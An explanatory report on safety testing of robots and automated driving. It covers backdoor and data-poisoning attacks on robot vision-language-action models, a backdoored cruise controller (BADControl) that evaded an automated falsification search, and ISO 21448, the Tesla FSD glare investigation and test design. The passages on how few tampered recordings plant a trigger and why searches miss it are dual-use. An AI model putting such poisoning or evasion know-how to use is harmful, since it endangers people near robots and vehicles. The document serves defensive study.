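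The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Few robots in everyday use run models of this kind yet, and a successful attack could easily pass for an ordinary malfunction. If a robot arm dropped one box in a month, its owner would probably blame the gripper. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software also went undetected for years in millions of cars, despite regulators' tests.

The stronger reason for concern is how developers build these models. They download public recordings of robots at work, start from models that other people have trained, and sometimes pay an outside company to do the training. An attacker using GoBA only has to get tampered recordings into the training data. BadVLA requires control of the training itself, which an outside company would have. Retraining on clean data doesn't necessarily help, because INFUSE, an attack on which Fu and colleagues tested their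 monitor, survives it. One tampered model could therefore end up in the products of many companies that had each done their own training and testing.

For a maker with a limited budget, accidental triggers deserve most of the attention, because they are common and already cause harm. Planted triggers justify precautions while precautions are still cheap, especially before a shared model is installed on thousands of machines.

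### Checking where data and models come from

A provenance check is one such precaution. The developer records where each recording and model file came from, who has handled it and whether it has changed. Software can compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with the one its publisher lists. If someone has altered the file since publication, the fingerprints won't match. This check doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, and it doesn't depend on how well the model scores.

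Looking through the recordings is a poor way to find tampering. The lowest level that Xu and colleagues tried was 0.31% of 432 demonstrations, or one or two recordings, and the attack still worked in almost 99% of runs. A reviewer who watched a random tenth of the recordings would have at least an 80% chance of seeing none of the altered ones. Xu and colleagues recommend tracking where recordings come from and using software to look for rare or nearly duplicate recordings in which a safety-critical movement, such as opening the gripper, comes at a critical moment.

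A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one its publisher released. If the publisher or a dataset contributor tampered with the file before its release, it still passes the check. The check would not have exposed Volkswagen, which wrote its own software. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that large datasets have too many contributors for any single organisation to realistically vet them all.

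The records are still useful if a trigger turns up in one model. The developer can use them to trace the recordings responsible, find every other model trained on those recordings and retrain those models without the bad data. Without the records, each owner would have to wait for the trigger to appear.

Provenance checks do nothing about accidental triggers. Nobody tampered with the cars that failed to brake for reflective strips, and perfect records of their training data would not have prevented the failure. Xu and colleagues also suggest having separate software check whether opening the gripper makes sense, for example by using force readings, and delay the movement if it doesn't. This could prevent a drop whether the cause was an attacker's red dot or a badly placed camera. They haven't tested the idea, and it would do little against GoBA, where the arm opens its gripper only after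 moving the box to where the attacker wants it.

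## A cruise controller whose hidden fault escaped an automated search

Testers who don't know what might trigger a failure can use falsification, a method in which software searches a simulator for any situation that breaks a safety rule. Falsification has found many faults in driving software, but it missed nearly every chance to expose one that researchers had planted in a cruise controller. A fairly short calculation would probably have revealed that fault.

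### From a safety rule to a score

A falsification tool needs a rule that a computer can check, such as "the gap to the car in front must stay above 2 metres". Almost every run ends without a crash, so a plain yes or no would rate them all equally good and give the search little guidance. The tool therefore turns the rule into a score. In the usual convention, which *D4+* explains (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025), the score is positive if the run obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. Under the 2-metre rule, a run whose smallest gap was 9 metres scores 7, one whose smallest gap was 2.5 metres scores 0.5, and one whose smallest gap was 1 metre scores −1.

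The tool picks a starting position and a set of movements for the surrounding traffic, runs the simulation and calculates the score. An optimisation algorithm then uses the scores so far to choose the next set of movements, aiming for a lower score. This repeats until the score drops below zero or time runs out. The algorithm needs only the inputs and the scores, so it works on software the tester can't read.

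Many tools use time to collision as the score. This is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining 5 metres every second has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

One crash proves that the simulated car can break the rule, but a search that finds no crash proves very little, because the failure may lie where the algorithm didn't look. The search also stays within the situation the tester set up. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) points out that these tools usually start from a fixed template, such as one car braking in front of another, and vary only numbers like speed and distance. If the template has no roadworks, the search can't find a failure at roadworks.

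### Looking for the likeliest failure

The lowest-scoring situation is often absurd. An oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment will hit almost anything, so a developer learns little from the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. It chooses a disturbance at every step of the simulation, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace. It adds a penalty of −ln(p) for each disturbance with probability p, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

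Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the lowest total score is also the most likely. Two events with a probability of 1 in 10 score 2.3 each, or 4.6 together, while a single 1-in-1,000 event scores 6.9, so the search ranks the two ordinary events ahead of the rare one.

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft that started in positions likely to cause a conflict. In 18 encounters, the search found a path that brought the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In the other 82, they couldn't tell whether no such path existed or the search had missed it.

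*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to return unavoidable crashes and to find the same kinds repeatedly. The penalty for unlikely events can also steer the search away from failures, because normal traffic has the smallest penalty and rarely causes a crash. Developers often add a hint, such as a reward for bringing a pedestrian closer to the car.

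Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) searched without the hint in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Their method saves partial runs so it can later continue from ones that didn't look promising at first. It found collisions in simulated pedestrian-crossing scenarios where two earlier search methods had found none.

### What automated tests have found

An older project shows how much a simpler kind of automated test could find. In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues describe five years of work with a tool called ASTAA on 17 systems, including robots, unmanned vehicles and robotics software libraries. ASTAA intercepts messages between the parts of a running system, replaces some values with ones likely to cause errors, and checks whether the system crashes, freezes or breaks a safety rule. It does this without using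 a score to guide its tests.

The researchers analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects. In two examples, the machine's own state triggered the failure. One vehicle ignored its speed limit in reverse because the software compared the limit with a negative speed. A robot sped up indefinitely when its speed reading became "not a number", a value computers use for undefined results. Any comparison with that value comes out false, so the software's check never detected that the robot was going too fast.

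ASTAA also found that a robot arm could swing into its own base. The developers dismissed the report because they thought the input was implausible. A few weeks later, they accidentally caused the same failure on the real arm and badly damaged an expensive tool at its end. These bugs come from an earlier generation of software, so their number is weak evidence of how many bugs robots have in 2026, but developers can still dismiss a test failure because its input looks unlikely.

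Acero, a falsification tool from 2023, controls one car and searches for manoeuvres that make a nearby self-driving car break a safety rule. It rejects any manoeuvre in which its own car crashes or breaks certain traffic laws. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues report 7,000 simulated tests on openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and Autoware, a self-driving system. Acero found 341 violations, which the researchers grouped into 28 distinct manoeuvres. About 73% of the violations ended in a collision.

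Some of these failures, like the warehouse robot's, occurred only under a combination of conditions. In one, a car cut in front of openpilot from a patch of glare, and openpilot steered into the motorway barrier. This crash happened only when the road was wet and the sun was overhead rather than behind the car. The researchers traced another failure to a setting in Autoware that had switched off part of its braking logic, and changing the setting prevented the crash.

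The score did help. In tests without extra traffic, Acero found violations in 179 of 3,500 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers switched off the guidance, it found 16 in 700, or 2.3%. (The paper gives this second rate as 1.4%, which doesn't match its own count.)

### A controller with one bad rhythm

Acero was therefore a reasonable tool to try on a cruise controller with a planted trigger. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues did so in *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Their controller was for adaptive cruise control, which speeds a car up or slows it down to keep a set distance from the car in front.

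The tests covered two common designs. A PID controller measures how far the gap to the car ahead is from its target, how that error has built up over time and how fast it is changing, and multiplies each by a fixed number. An LQR controller multiplies several measurements, such as the gap and the difference in speed, by fixed numbers chosen to balance accurate following against control effort. Neither contains a neural network. Engineers often calculate the fixed numbers from recorded driving, so an attacker who alters the recordings can influence the numbers.

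The tampered controller follows traffic normally, but it overreacts when the car in front speeds up and slows down in one particular rhythm. This is resonance, the same effect that makes a playground swing go higher when small pushes come at the right moment in each cycle. Equally strong pushes at the wrong moments mostly cancel out.

In traffic, the faulty car reacts late to the cars ahead. In one simulated crash, it was still braking when they had begun to speed up. It then accelerated to catch up and reached 100 km/h, after starting at 72, just as the cars ahead were slowing again. It hit the car in front at a speed difference of about 19 km/h. These swings in speed would have little chance to build up in a test where the lead car holds a steady speed or brakes only once.

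In the simulated tests, the attacker drove the first of three cars. The middle car had an ordinary cruise controller and passed the rhythm back to the third car, whose controller had the fault. An attack succeeded if the third car hit the middle one. The physical tests used only two small robotic vehicles, so the faulty one followed the attacker directly.

| Test | Attacker's changes of speed | Crashes without the fault | Crashes with the fault |
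|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, PID | Gentler | 0% | 33% |
| Simulated car, PID | Harder | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated car, LQR | Gentler | 0% | 78% |
| Simulated car, LQR | Harder | 0% | 100% |
| Small physical vehicle | Smallest | 0% | 50% |
| Small physical vehicle | Two larger sizes | 0% | 100% |

The physical vehicles moved at only 1 metre per second, and the researchers made just three runs per attack. Still, the contrast with the untampered controller is clear, and the fault worked outside the simulator.

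Burbano and colleagues also planted the fault in simulated lane-keeping controllers. The cars strayed over the line by 62% of their width with PID and 43% with LQR, while cars with clean controllers did not cross it. This comparison is less informative because the researchers chose a disturbance just strong enough to bring a car with a clean controller to the line.

### Why the search went the wrong way

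The researchers ran Acero 30 times on each tampered cruise controller, for more than 15 hours per controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. The researchers are unlikely to have misused the tool, since some of the people who built Acero also worked on *BADControl*.

At each step, Acero simulated the results of several combinations of throttle and brake and kept the one with the lowest time to collision. But to set off the fault, the attacker first has to let the time to collision rise.

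In this invented example, each number is the time to collision, in seconds, between the faulty car and the car in front.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acero's choice at each step | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Path to the crash | 8 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

At step 1, Acero compares the two paths' scores, 6 and 11, and keeps the path with 6. The following car then detects the smaller gap, slows down and settles at a safe distance, so the score stops falling at 4. The other path has a higher score until step 4, but Acero already dropped it at step 1. The 2023 version of Acero also drew its next options only from the direction that had just lowered the score, which made it even less likely to change direction.

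Thirty runs without a crash are also weak evidence. By the rule of three, Acero could still have up to a 10% chance of finding a crash in each run on the LQR controller. The single crash with the PID controller may have had nothing to do with the planted fault, since the researchers don't report running Acero on the clean version.

### Would a different search have found it?

A search that scores the whole run at the end would not reject a path because of a temporary rise. D4+, the tool from Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues, scores runs this way. Its attacker chooses how hard to brake or accelerate every six seconds, and the software fills in a smooth curve between those points. The simulated cars behind the attacker use ordinary, untampered cruise controllers.

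When traffic had already reached cruising speed, D4+ found 1,840 crashes with one search algorithm and 869 with another. In many of these crashes, the attacker pulled away to open a gap and then braked hard, sometimes repeating the manoeuvre if the first attempt failed. Because Acero chooses actions one step at a time, it would tend to reject the initial move of pulling away.

D4+ would thus have had a much better chance of exposing the tampered controller, but *BADControl* reports no such test, even though Luis Burbano worked on both projects. Any crash would also have to be judged by the gap, since ordinary controllers crashed most often in D4+ when they kept gaps of about 7 to 9 metres, and much less often at 11 metres or more. A crash at 8 metres would show only that the gap was too short, but one at the 15 or 20 metres used in *BADControl* would be more suspicious.

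Lee and colleagues' differential version of adaptive stress testing is one way to separate the two causes. It runs two systems side by side and looks for a situation in which the first fails and the second doesn't. With a trusted controller as the second system, the search would tend to find crashes caused by the fault. The same comparison could help after a software update like Waymo's in August 2025, with the old version as the baseline, provided the simulator includes school buses.

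Looking further ahead makes the search much larger. Suppose the attacker has five options at each of 12 steps. Choosing the best option one step at a time takes 60 trials, while trying every sequence takes 5^12, or about 244 million. Practical tools test only a small sample of those sequences, and the best way to choose the sample depends on the situation.

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared a learning-based search with one that repeatedly samples around its best results so far. In a single line of cars, the learning-based search found an average of 104 crashes per 1,000 attempts and the sampling search found 528. On a road with several lanes, the learning-based search found 155 and the sampling search found 118. A tester who used only one of them could easily have picked the weaker one for the scenario being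 tested.

A different score might have helped more than a longer search. The tool could score each test by the ratio of the following car's speed changes to the lead car's. This ratio would rise as the attacker approached the rhythm that triggers the fault, even without a crash, so it could guide the search.

The tester could even skip the optimisation and try a range of rhythms from slow to fast, because the attacker doesn't have to match the rhythm perfectly. In Burbano and colleagues' simulations, moderate random error in the attacker's driving didn't reduce the number of crashes, and with larger error about 60% of them still happened. Thirty runs at well-chosen rhythms might therefore have found the fault that thirty runs of Acero missed. But a tester who thinks of checking for resonance can usually calculate it directly.

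### Bounding the amplification

The calculation relies on a property of linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output. If the car in front varies its speed in a steady rhythm, a linear following car settles into the same rhythm, with larger or smaller swings and some delay. Write ω (omega) for the rhythm and g(ω) for the size of the following car's swings divided by the size of the lead car's. The worst-case amplification, which control engineers call the H-infinity norm, is

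G = the largest value of g(ω) over all rhythms ω.

Any pattern of speeding up and slowing down is a sum of steady rhythms, so G bounds the response to every pattern, including those no tester has thought of. An engineer can compute G from the controller's few fixed numbers and a model of the car, without simulating any crashes. A resonance would appear as a peak in g(ω) whether someone planted it by tampering with the data or the engineers accidentally tuned the controller badly, so this check works against both.

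Burbano and colleagues go further and build the limit into the design. They first tried the standard remedy of penalising large values while the software tunes the controller. This cut the PID cruise controller's worst-case amplification from about 1.5 to 1.1, but the LQR cruise controller's stayed at about 5.2. The penalty in the LQR method acts on intermediate quantities, so the final controller can still have a sharp peak.

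Their stronger remedy for LQR allows for the possibility that someone may have changed every number in the recordings by up to a set amount, ε. Among the controllers that keep G below a chosen limit, γ (gamma), for every version of the data within that range, it selects the one that performs best on the recordings as they stand. There are infinitely many such versions, but a theorem from control theory replaces them with a single condition that standard software can solve. The resulting controller responds to different rhythms much like a clean one. Burbano and colleagues report that attacks on the protected controller caused no crashes in several simulations.

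The guarantee holds only if the attacker changed the recordings by no more than ε. It also relies on a linear model of the car near a chosen operating point, such as steady driving at 80 km/h. A real car departs from this model when it brakes as hard as its tyres allow, which often happens just before a crash.

A limit on amplification doesn't rule out crashes either. Suppose the gap can swing at most twice as much as the lead car's position. If the lead car swings steadily by 5 metres, the gap changes by no more than 10 metres, so a 15-metre gap is safe. An 8-metre swing could change the gap by 16 metres and close it. These figures apply once the swings have become regular, and the gap can briefly change by more if the swinging starts suddenly. The engineer has to combine the limit with a sensible following distance and emergency braking.

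### Controllers made from neural networks

The calculation is possible because the cruise controller has only a few fixed numbers and the car's motion follows known equations. Neural networks generally aren't linear. A network might respond mildly to a small swing and violently to a slightly larger one, so measuring its response to each rhythm separately doesn't show how strongly it could respond to other inputs.

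Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system obeys a rule, has other techniques for such cases. One is reachability analysis, which starts with every state the vehicle could be in now and calculates a region that contains every state it could be in a moment later. If the software repeats this step and the region never includes a crash, the vehicle is safe for the period covered. The calculation usually has to overestimate the region to stay manageable, so after many steps the region may include crashes that could never happen. The proof then fails even though the controller may be safe.

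Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues note that reachability analysis can cover systems with learned controllers, but that verification methods usually scale poorly. As of late 2026, there still seems to be no public proof that a complete vision-language-action model such as OpenVLA behaves safely. One difficulty is the size of these models. Another is that nobody has an exact description of every camera image that contains a pedestrian, whereas an engineer can state a rule about a gap in metres exactly.

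Proofs are more practical for the simple parts that remain. Many self-driving systems use neural networks to interpret the scene and a PID or LQR controller to carry out the plan, and an engineer can limit that controller's amplification. This keeps the controller from overreacting to a reasonable plan. It wouldn't have helped Waymo's cars at the school buses, where the software decided to move off and the controls presumably carried out that decision.

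## ISO 21448 and the attempt to list dangerous conditions in advance

Engineers can calculate how strongly a cruise controller will amplify another car's movements, but not whether a camera will recognise a pedestrian. Carmakers therefore try to list the conditions that could cause recognition errors, then check how the car handles each one. The main guide to this work is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

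### Hazards in a car with no broken part

ISO 21448 covers dangers caused by functional insufficiencies. Some are gaps in the specification, where the car does what its designers intended but they failed to provide for some situation. A car designed to stop for a school bus, but not to stay stopped, would have such a gap. Others are performance limits, as when a camera can't pick out a pedestrian against the sun. The companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug, and assumes the car is safe when everything works as designed.

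A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off hazardous behaviour in a car with no broken parts. For road vehicles, this is much the same as an accidental contextual trigger. It can include foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems able to drive itself.

The 2022 edition applies to every level of driving automation. It also covers remote assistance that can affect the car's decisions, and hazards that arise when functions that are safe separately are combined. The two known causes of Waymo's school bus violations were a wrong answer from a remote assistant and a clash between a new prediction method and an old rule about giving way. An engineer who followed the standard should therefore have considered both, but following it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of those particular cases.

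### Four areas

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios within a car's operational design domain into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a well-lit crossing, for whom the car brakes | Low sun that washes out the camera image |
| **Unknown** | An odd-looking trailer that nobody listed but the car handles well | Reflective strips that hide a pedestrian, before anyone tested them |

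ISO 21448 aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Analysis and testing identify unknown scenarios, and changes to the car then make all the known ones safe or rare enough to accept.

The sorting of scenarios applies to only one version of the software. Before August 2025, waiting beside a school bus was apparently safe for a Waymo car, and then a new release made it hazardous without anyone noticing. A developer who updates the software every few weeks has to consider each time which scenarios might have changed category.

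### Low sun, from the list to the road

Suppose engineers are designing automatic braking that relies on one forward-facing camera. They first describe what the function should do and where it should work. They then identify the hazards, starting with the harm. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian and kill them, so the engineers set a limit on how often they will accept that happening.

Next they work backwards to possible causes, going through the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and the ways a driver might misuse the system. Someone suggests low sun, which overloads part of the camera's sensor and leaves a white patch in the image. The perception software cannot detect a pedestrian inside that patch, so the planning software treats the road as empty and never sends a command to the brakes, which work perfectly. Low sun is the triggering condition, and the camera's inability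 to handle it is the performance limit.

The engineers judge this response unacceptable and change the design. They could add a radar, which sunlight doesn't blind. They could also make the car slow down in glare, or have it warn the driver and hand over control. The last two options require the car to detect glare, and that detection can itself fail under certain conditions.

Engineers then test how the car's individual functions, and the complete car, handle the known scenario. To test sensing, they might place a bright lamp behind a dummy. To test planning, they could delete a pedestrian from the perception software's output for a second and see what the car does. Finally, they drive the complete car towards a dummy at sunrise. ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios separately, so the car also has to drive in conditions nobody has chosen, in the hope of meeting something the analysis missed,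 perhaps sunlight reflected off a wet road.

The developer weighs this evidence before deciding on release, and the standard also requires monitoring afterwards. If a new triggering condition is found, the engineers return to an earlier step. The procedure covers low sun thoroughly because somebody suggested it. If nobody had, the lamp, the deleted pedestrian and the sunrise test would be missing, and the car might still pass every other test.

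### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Carmakers have known about glare for as long as cars have had cameras, yet it is at the centre of a large American investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from the system to rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and alert the driver.

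In November 2023 a Tesla using FSD hit a pedestrian in a fatal crash, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla reported the crash to the safety regulator NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation that October, after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

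By the time it closed that stage in March 2026, the agency was examining nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

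Poor visibility was thus a known hazard, and Tesla had chosen to hand control to the driver, a remedy that ISO 21448 recognises. The remedy seems to have had the same weakness as the system it was protecting. If the software has to judge from the camera image whether visibility is too poor, a hazy image of an empty road and a hazy image that hides a car may look alike. A test of FSD in clear weather would never exercise this software. A test in glare might also miss the weakness if an attentive safety driver took over before the missing warning mattered and the tester recorded only that nothing was hit.

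Tesla's own analysis suggests that the update, had it been installed, might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that the crashes may have been undercounted, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It planned to examine six more recent incidents and didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

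In July the agency sent Tesla a list of questions that closely resemble the ISO 21448 steps. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks which visibility conditions the system can't recognise, and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear conditions. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data used to train and test the detection software. Another question is about Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Tesla may have had a reasonable motive, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but a less noticeable alert gives less help to a driver who has stopped paying attention.

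The letter also quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If Tesla treated that as the operational design domain, its list of triggering conditions would have to cover every kind of weather people drive in.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on Tesla's tests and design changes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). There appears to have been no recall by early December, and the investigation still seems to be open. A crash rate can't be calculated from nine crashes alone, which is presumably why NHTSA asked for monthly mileage with FSD on and off. Without that mileage, nobody outside Tesla can say how much more dangerous the system is in glare than in clear weather, or how it compares in glare with human drivers,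 who also see badly into the sun.

### Ten factors and a million combinations

Developers usually test a list of conditions with scenario-based testing, in which they build a catalogue of traffic situations and run the car through them. To turn an entry such as "pedestrian crosses in low sun" into a test, they must specify details such as the height of the sun, the car's speed and the pedestrian's clothes.

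A scenario described by ten factors with four values each has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. At five minutes each on a test track, they would take about ten years of testing day and night. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, from ASAM, an industry body that develops standards for vehicle testing, notes that nobody can run every scenario and recommends extensive virtual testing. But even a simulator can cover every combination only if the list of factors stays this short, because five more factors with four values each would multiply the number by 1,024.

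Testers can avoid most of these runs if they assume that a failure depends on only a few factors at once. A covering array for pairs is a set of tests in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 720 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of factors.

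Twenty-eight tests are enough to cover all 720 pairs of values. A standard design covers every pair among five four-valued factors in 16 tests. To cover ten factors, the tester assigns two to each of the design's five columns. If sun height and road surface share a column, for example, both take their first value in the same tests, both take their second value in the same tests, and so on. These 16 tests cover every pair except those in which two factors sharing a column have differently numbered values. Each column has 12 such pairs, and 12 more tests cover them for all five columns at once. Computer searches can find slightly smaller sets.

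Testing every pair of levels would have helped the warehouse robot. For ASTM's 300 combinations of surroundings, 25 tests can cover every pair, so one of them would have taken place on a wet floor in dim light.

Suppose that a car fails to detect a pedestrian only when the sun is low, the road is wet, the windscreen is dirty and the pedestrian wears pale clothes. Those four factors alone have 256 combinations. If the dangerous combination is equally likely to be any of them, 28 tests have at most an 11% chance of including it. The car could therefore pass all 28 tests and still have this fault, even though the tests cover every pair of conditions.

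Covering every set of four values takes at least 256 tests, and a known mathematical design does it in 1,024. Running 1,024 tests, about a thousandth of the full million, is practical in simulation. On a track, testers would have to wait for the right sun and weather conditions.

### How many conditions a fault needs

Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause real failures. The best-known figures come from work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined reported faults in several kinds of software and counted how many conditions it took to trigger each one.

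| Software | Faults needing one condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Four or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |

No fault needed more than six conditions to trigger it. This supports using covering arrays, since testing every pair of conditions would have triggered between 70% and 97% of the faults, and testing every set of four would have triggered nearly all of them.

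The figures are harder to apply to a self-driving car. A conventional program often fails because of a few explicit rules, such as a limit that the program doesn't check when the vehicle is in reverse. A neural network combines thousands of pixel values, and nobody knows whether its failures involve so few conditions. The figures also count only the faults that people found. Faults that require many conditions are harder to find, so they may be more common than the table suggests.

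Choosing four values for each factor also leaves the values between them untested. Glare varies continuously, and a car that copes with the sun at 5 and 15 degrees above the horizon might fail at 10.

A covering array also can't include a value that isn't on its list. If the choices for clothing are black, white, blue and red, the tests will never include reflective strips. An ordinary array doesn't vary what happens over time either. Waymo's cars stopped correctly for school buses and failed some seconds later, so a tester would need factors such as how long the bus waits and what the traffic behind it does.

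### Nine engineers on when to stop testing

If developers cannot tell from the length of a catalogue or the coverage of its pairs whether they have tested enough, they need another way to decide. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues asked nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies how they decide, in interviews of about an hour each. Three of the interviewees were in China, two in Sweden and one each in Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. They included testers, engineers and a managing director, with between two and twelve years of experience.

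Most described scenario-based testing as a main part of their work. They take scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge and recorded driving, and some generate new ones with software. They run large numbers of scenarios in simulation, then move to real hardware, test tracks and public roads. None described an established method for deciding when the scenarios were comprehensive or realistic enough.

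In practice, they stop for a mixture of reasons. Some check the results against requirements written beforehand, or look at whether new driving data still contain surprises. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the numbers are inconclusive. Two also mentioned limits on time and resources, which can force a team to accept known limitations. One interviewee organises the evidence into a formal safety argument but still finds it hard to define "safe enough" in its top-level claim.

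Generating more scenarios doesn't necessarily help. One engineering manager warned that scenarios from an optimiser or an AI model can be unrealistic, and developers make the same complaint about falsification tools that return absurd crashes. Another interviewee described critical failures that appear only occasionally and that the team can't reproduce under what seem to be the same conditions. Some of these may well be contextual failures whose trigger nobody has recognised, so the conditions differ in a way the team hasn't noticed.

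Nine interviews are too few to show how common any practice is. The researchers found seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts, and none was based in the United States, where Waymo and Tesla do much of their testing. The researchers also relied on the interviewees' accounts without inspecting company records. Still, engineers have little reason to exaggerate their uncertainty about whether their tests are adequate, so the finding is credible, at least for companies like these.

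### What approval rules demand

Regulators face the same difficulty and mostly respond by asking the maker to justify its own choices. The United Nations rules of June 2026 don't set one list of scenarios that every car must pass. That makes sense for systems that work in very different places, but the maker and the approving authority must then decide whether the maker's list is long enough.

The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 contains a minimum set of traffic scenarios, and the maker has to add others relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain. The authority examines the safety concept, audits the company's safety management and has the vehicle tested. A maker that relies on simulation has to show that the simulator is credible.

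The regulation also suggests a number for acceptable risk, one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers may justify a different measure. Showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A new maker can't supply such evidence before approval, so it has to use its scenarios to argue that the risk is acceptable.

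The United States has no approval stage of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which deal mainly with equipment and crash protection, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals and which Tesla had certified itself. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the basis for the certification, including how far it depended on treating some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

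A maker can therefore put a car on American roads without showing a federal regulator its list of triggering conditions. In the FSD investigation, more than two and a half years passed after the fatal crash before NHTSA asked which visibility conditions the system couldn't recognise. An approval authority might have asked before the first sale, but it would still have needed a way to check the answer.

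### Robots on factory floors and in homes

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, instead concentrates on protective measures that should work whatever the controller does, such as guards, emergency stops and limits on speed or force. A fence protects people from a robot arm's wrong movement whether low light or an attacker's object triggered it, so designers don't have to predict the trigger.

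This works best when the danger is the arm hitting someone. It helps less when the arm stays within its speed limit but puts the wrong box on the wrong side of the table. Fences are also impractical for a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed. ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, comes closer to the thinking behind ISO 21448. It requires designers to ensure that wrong autonomous decisions don't create an unacceptable risk, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm from wrong ones. It doesn't list the rooms, lighting conditions and household objects to use when testing those decisions.

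From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The person detector that switches off a disinfection robot's lamps might need this assessment if it keeps learning. A model that only chooses which object to pick up generally would not, even if a bad choice could hurt someone, because it doesn't perform a safety function.

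### Acceptable risk and the unknown remainder

The goal of ISO 21448 is the absence of unreasonable risk, so its defenders argue that it doesn't need a complete catalogue of scenarios, which critics often point out is impossible. ASAM describes the task as showing that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown dangerous ones. Society already accepts some risk from human drivers, who also meet situations that no driving test included.

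This is a fair reply, and for known hazards it leads to a calculation that engineers can check. Suppose the sun is low and straight ahead for one hour of driving in 50, a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 1,000 hours, and the camera misses one in 100 of those pedestrians when the sun is low. The car then misses a pedestrian because of the sun about once in 5 million hours. If one in ten of the missed pedestrians dies, that is one death in 50 million hours, a fifth of the EU's suggested limit.

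The multiplication is correct only if pedestrians are no more likely to step out when the sun is low. But the sun is often low when people walk to work or school. If they step out twice as often then, this one cause uses up two-fifths of the limit. An engineer can correct for this with traffic data, then do the same for fog, dust and spray and add up the results.

The sum leaves out unknown hazards. Passing 10,000 catalogued scenarios doesn't show whether the missing ones would add a hundredth of the limit or ten times the limit. Adding a thousand more easy scenarios would make the catalogue look better without changing the risk.

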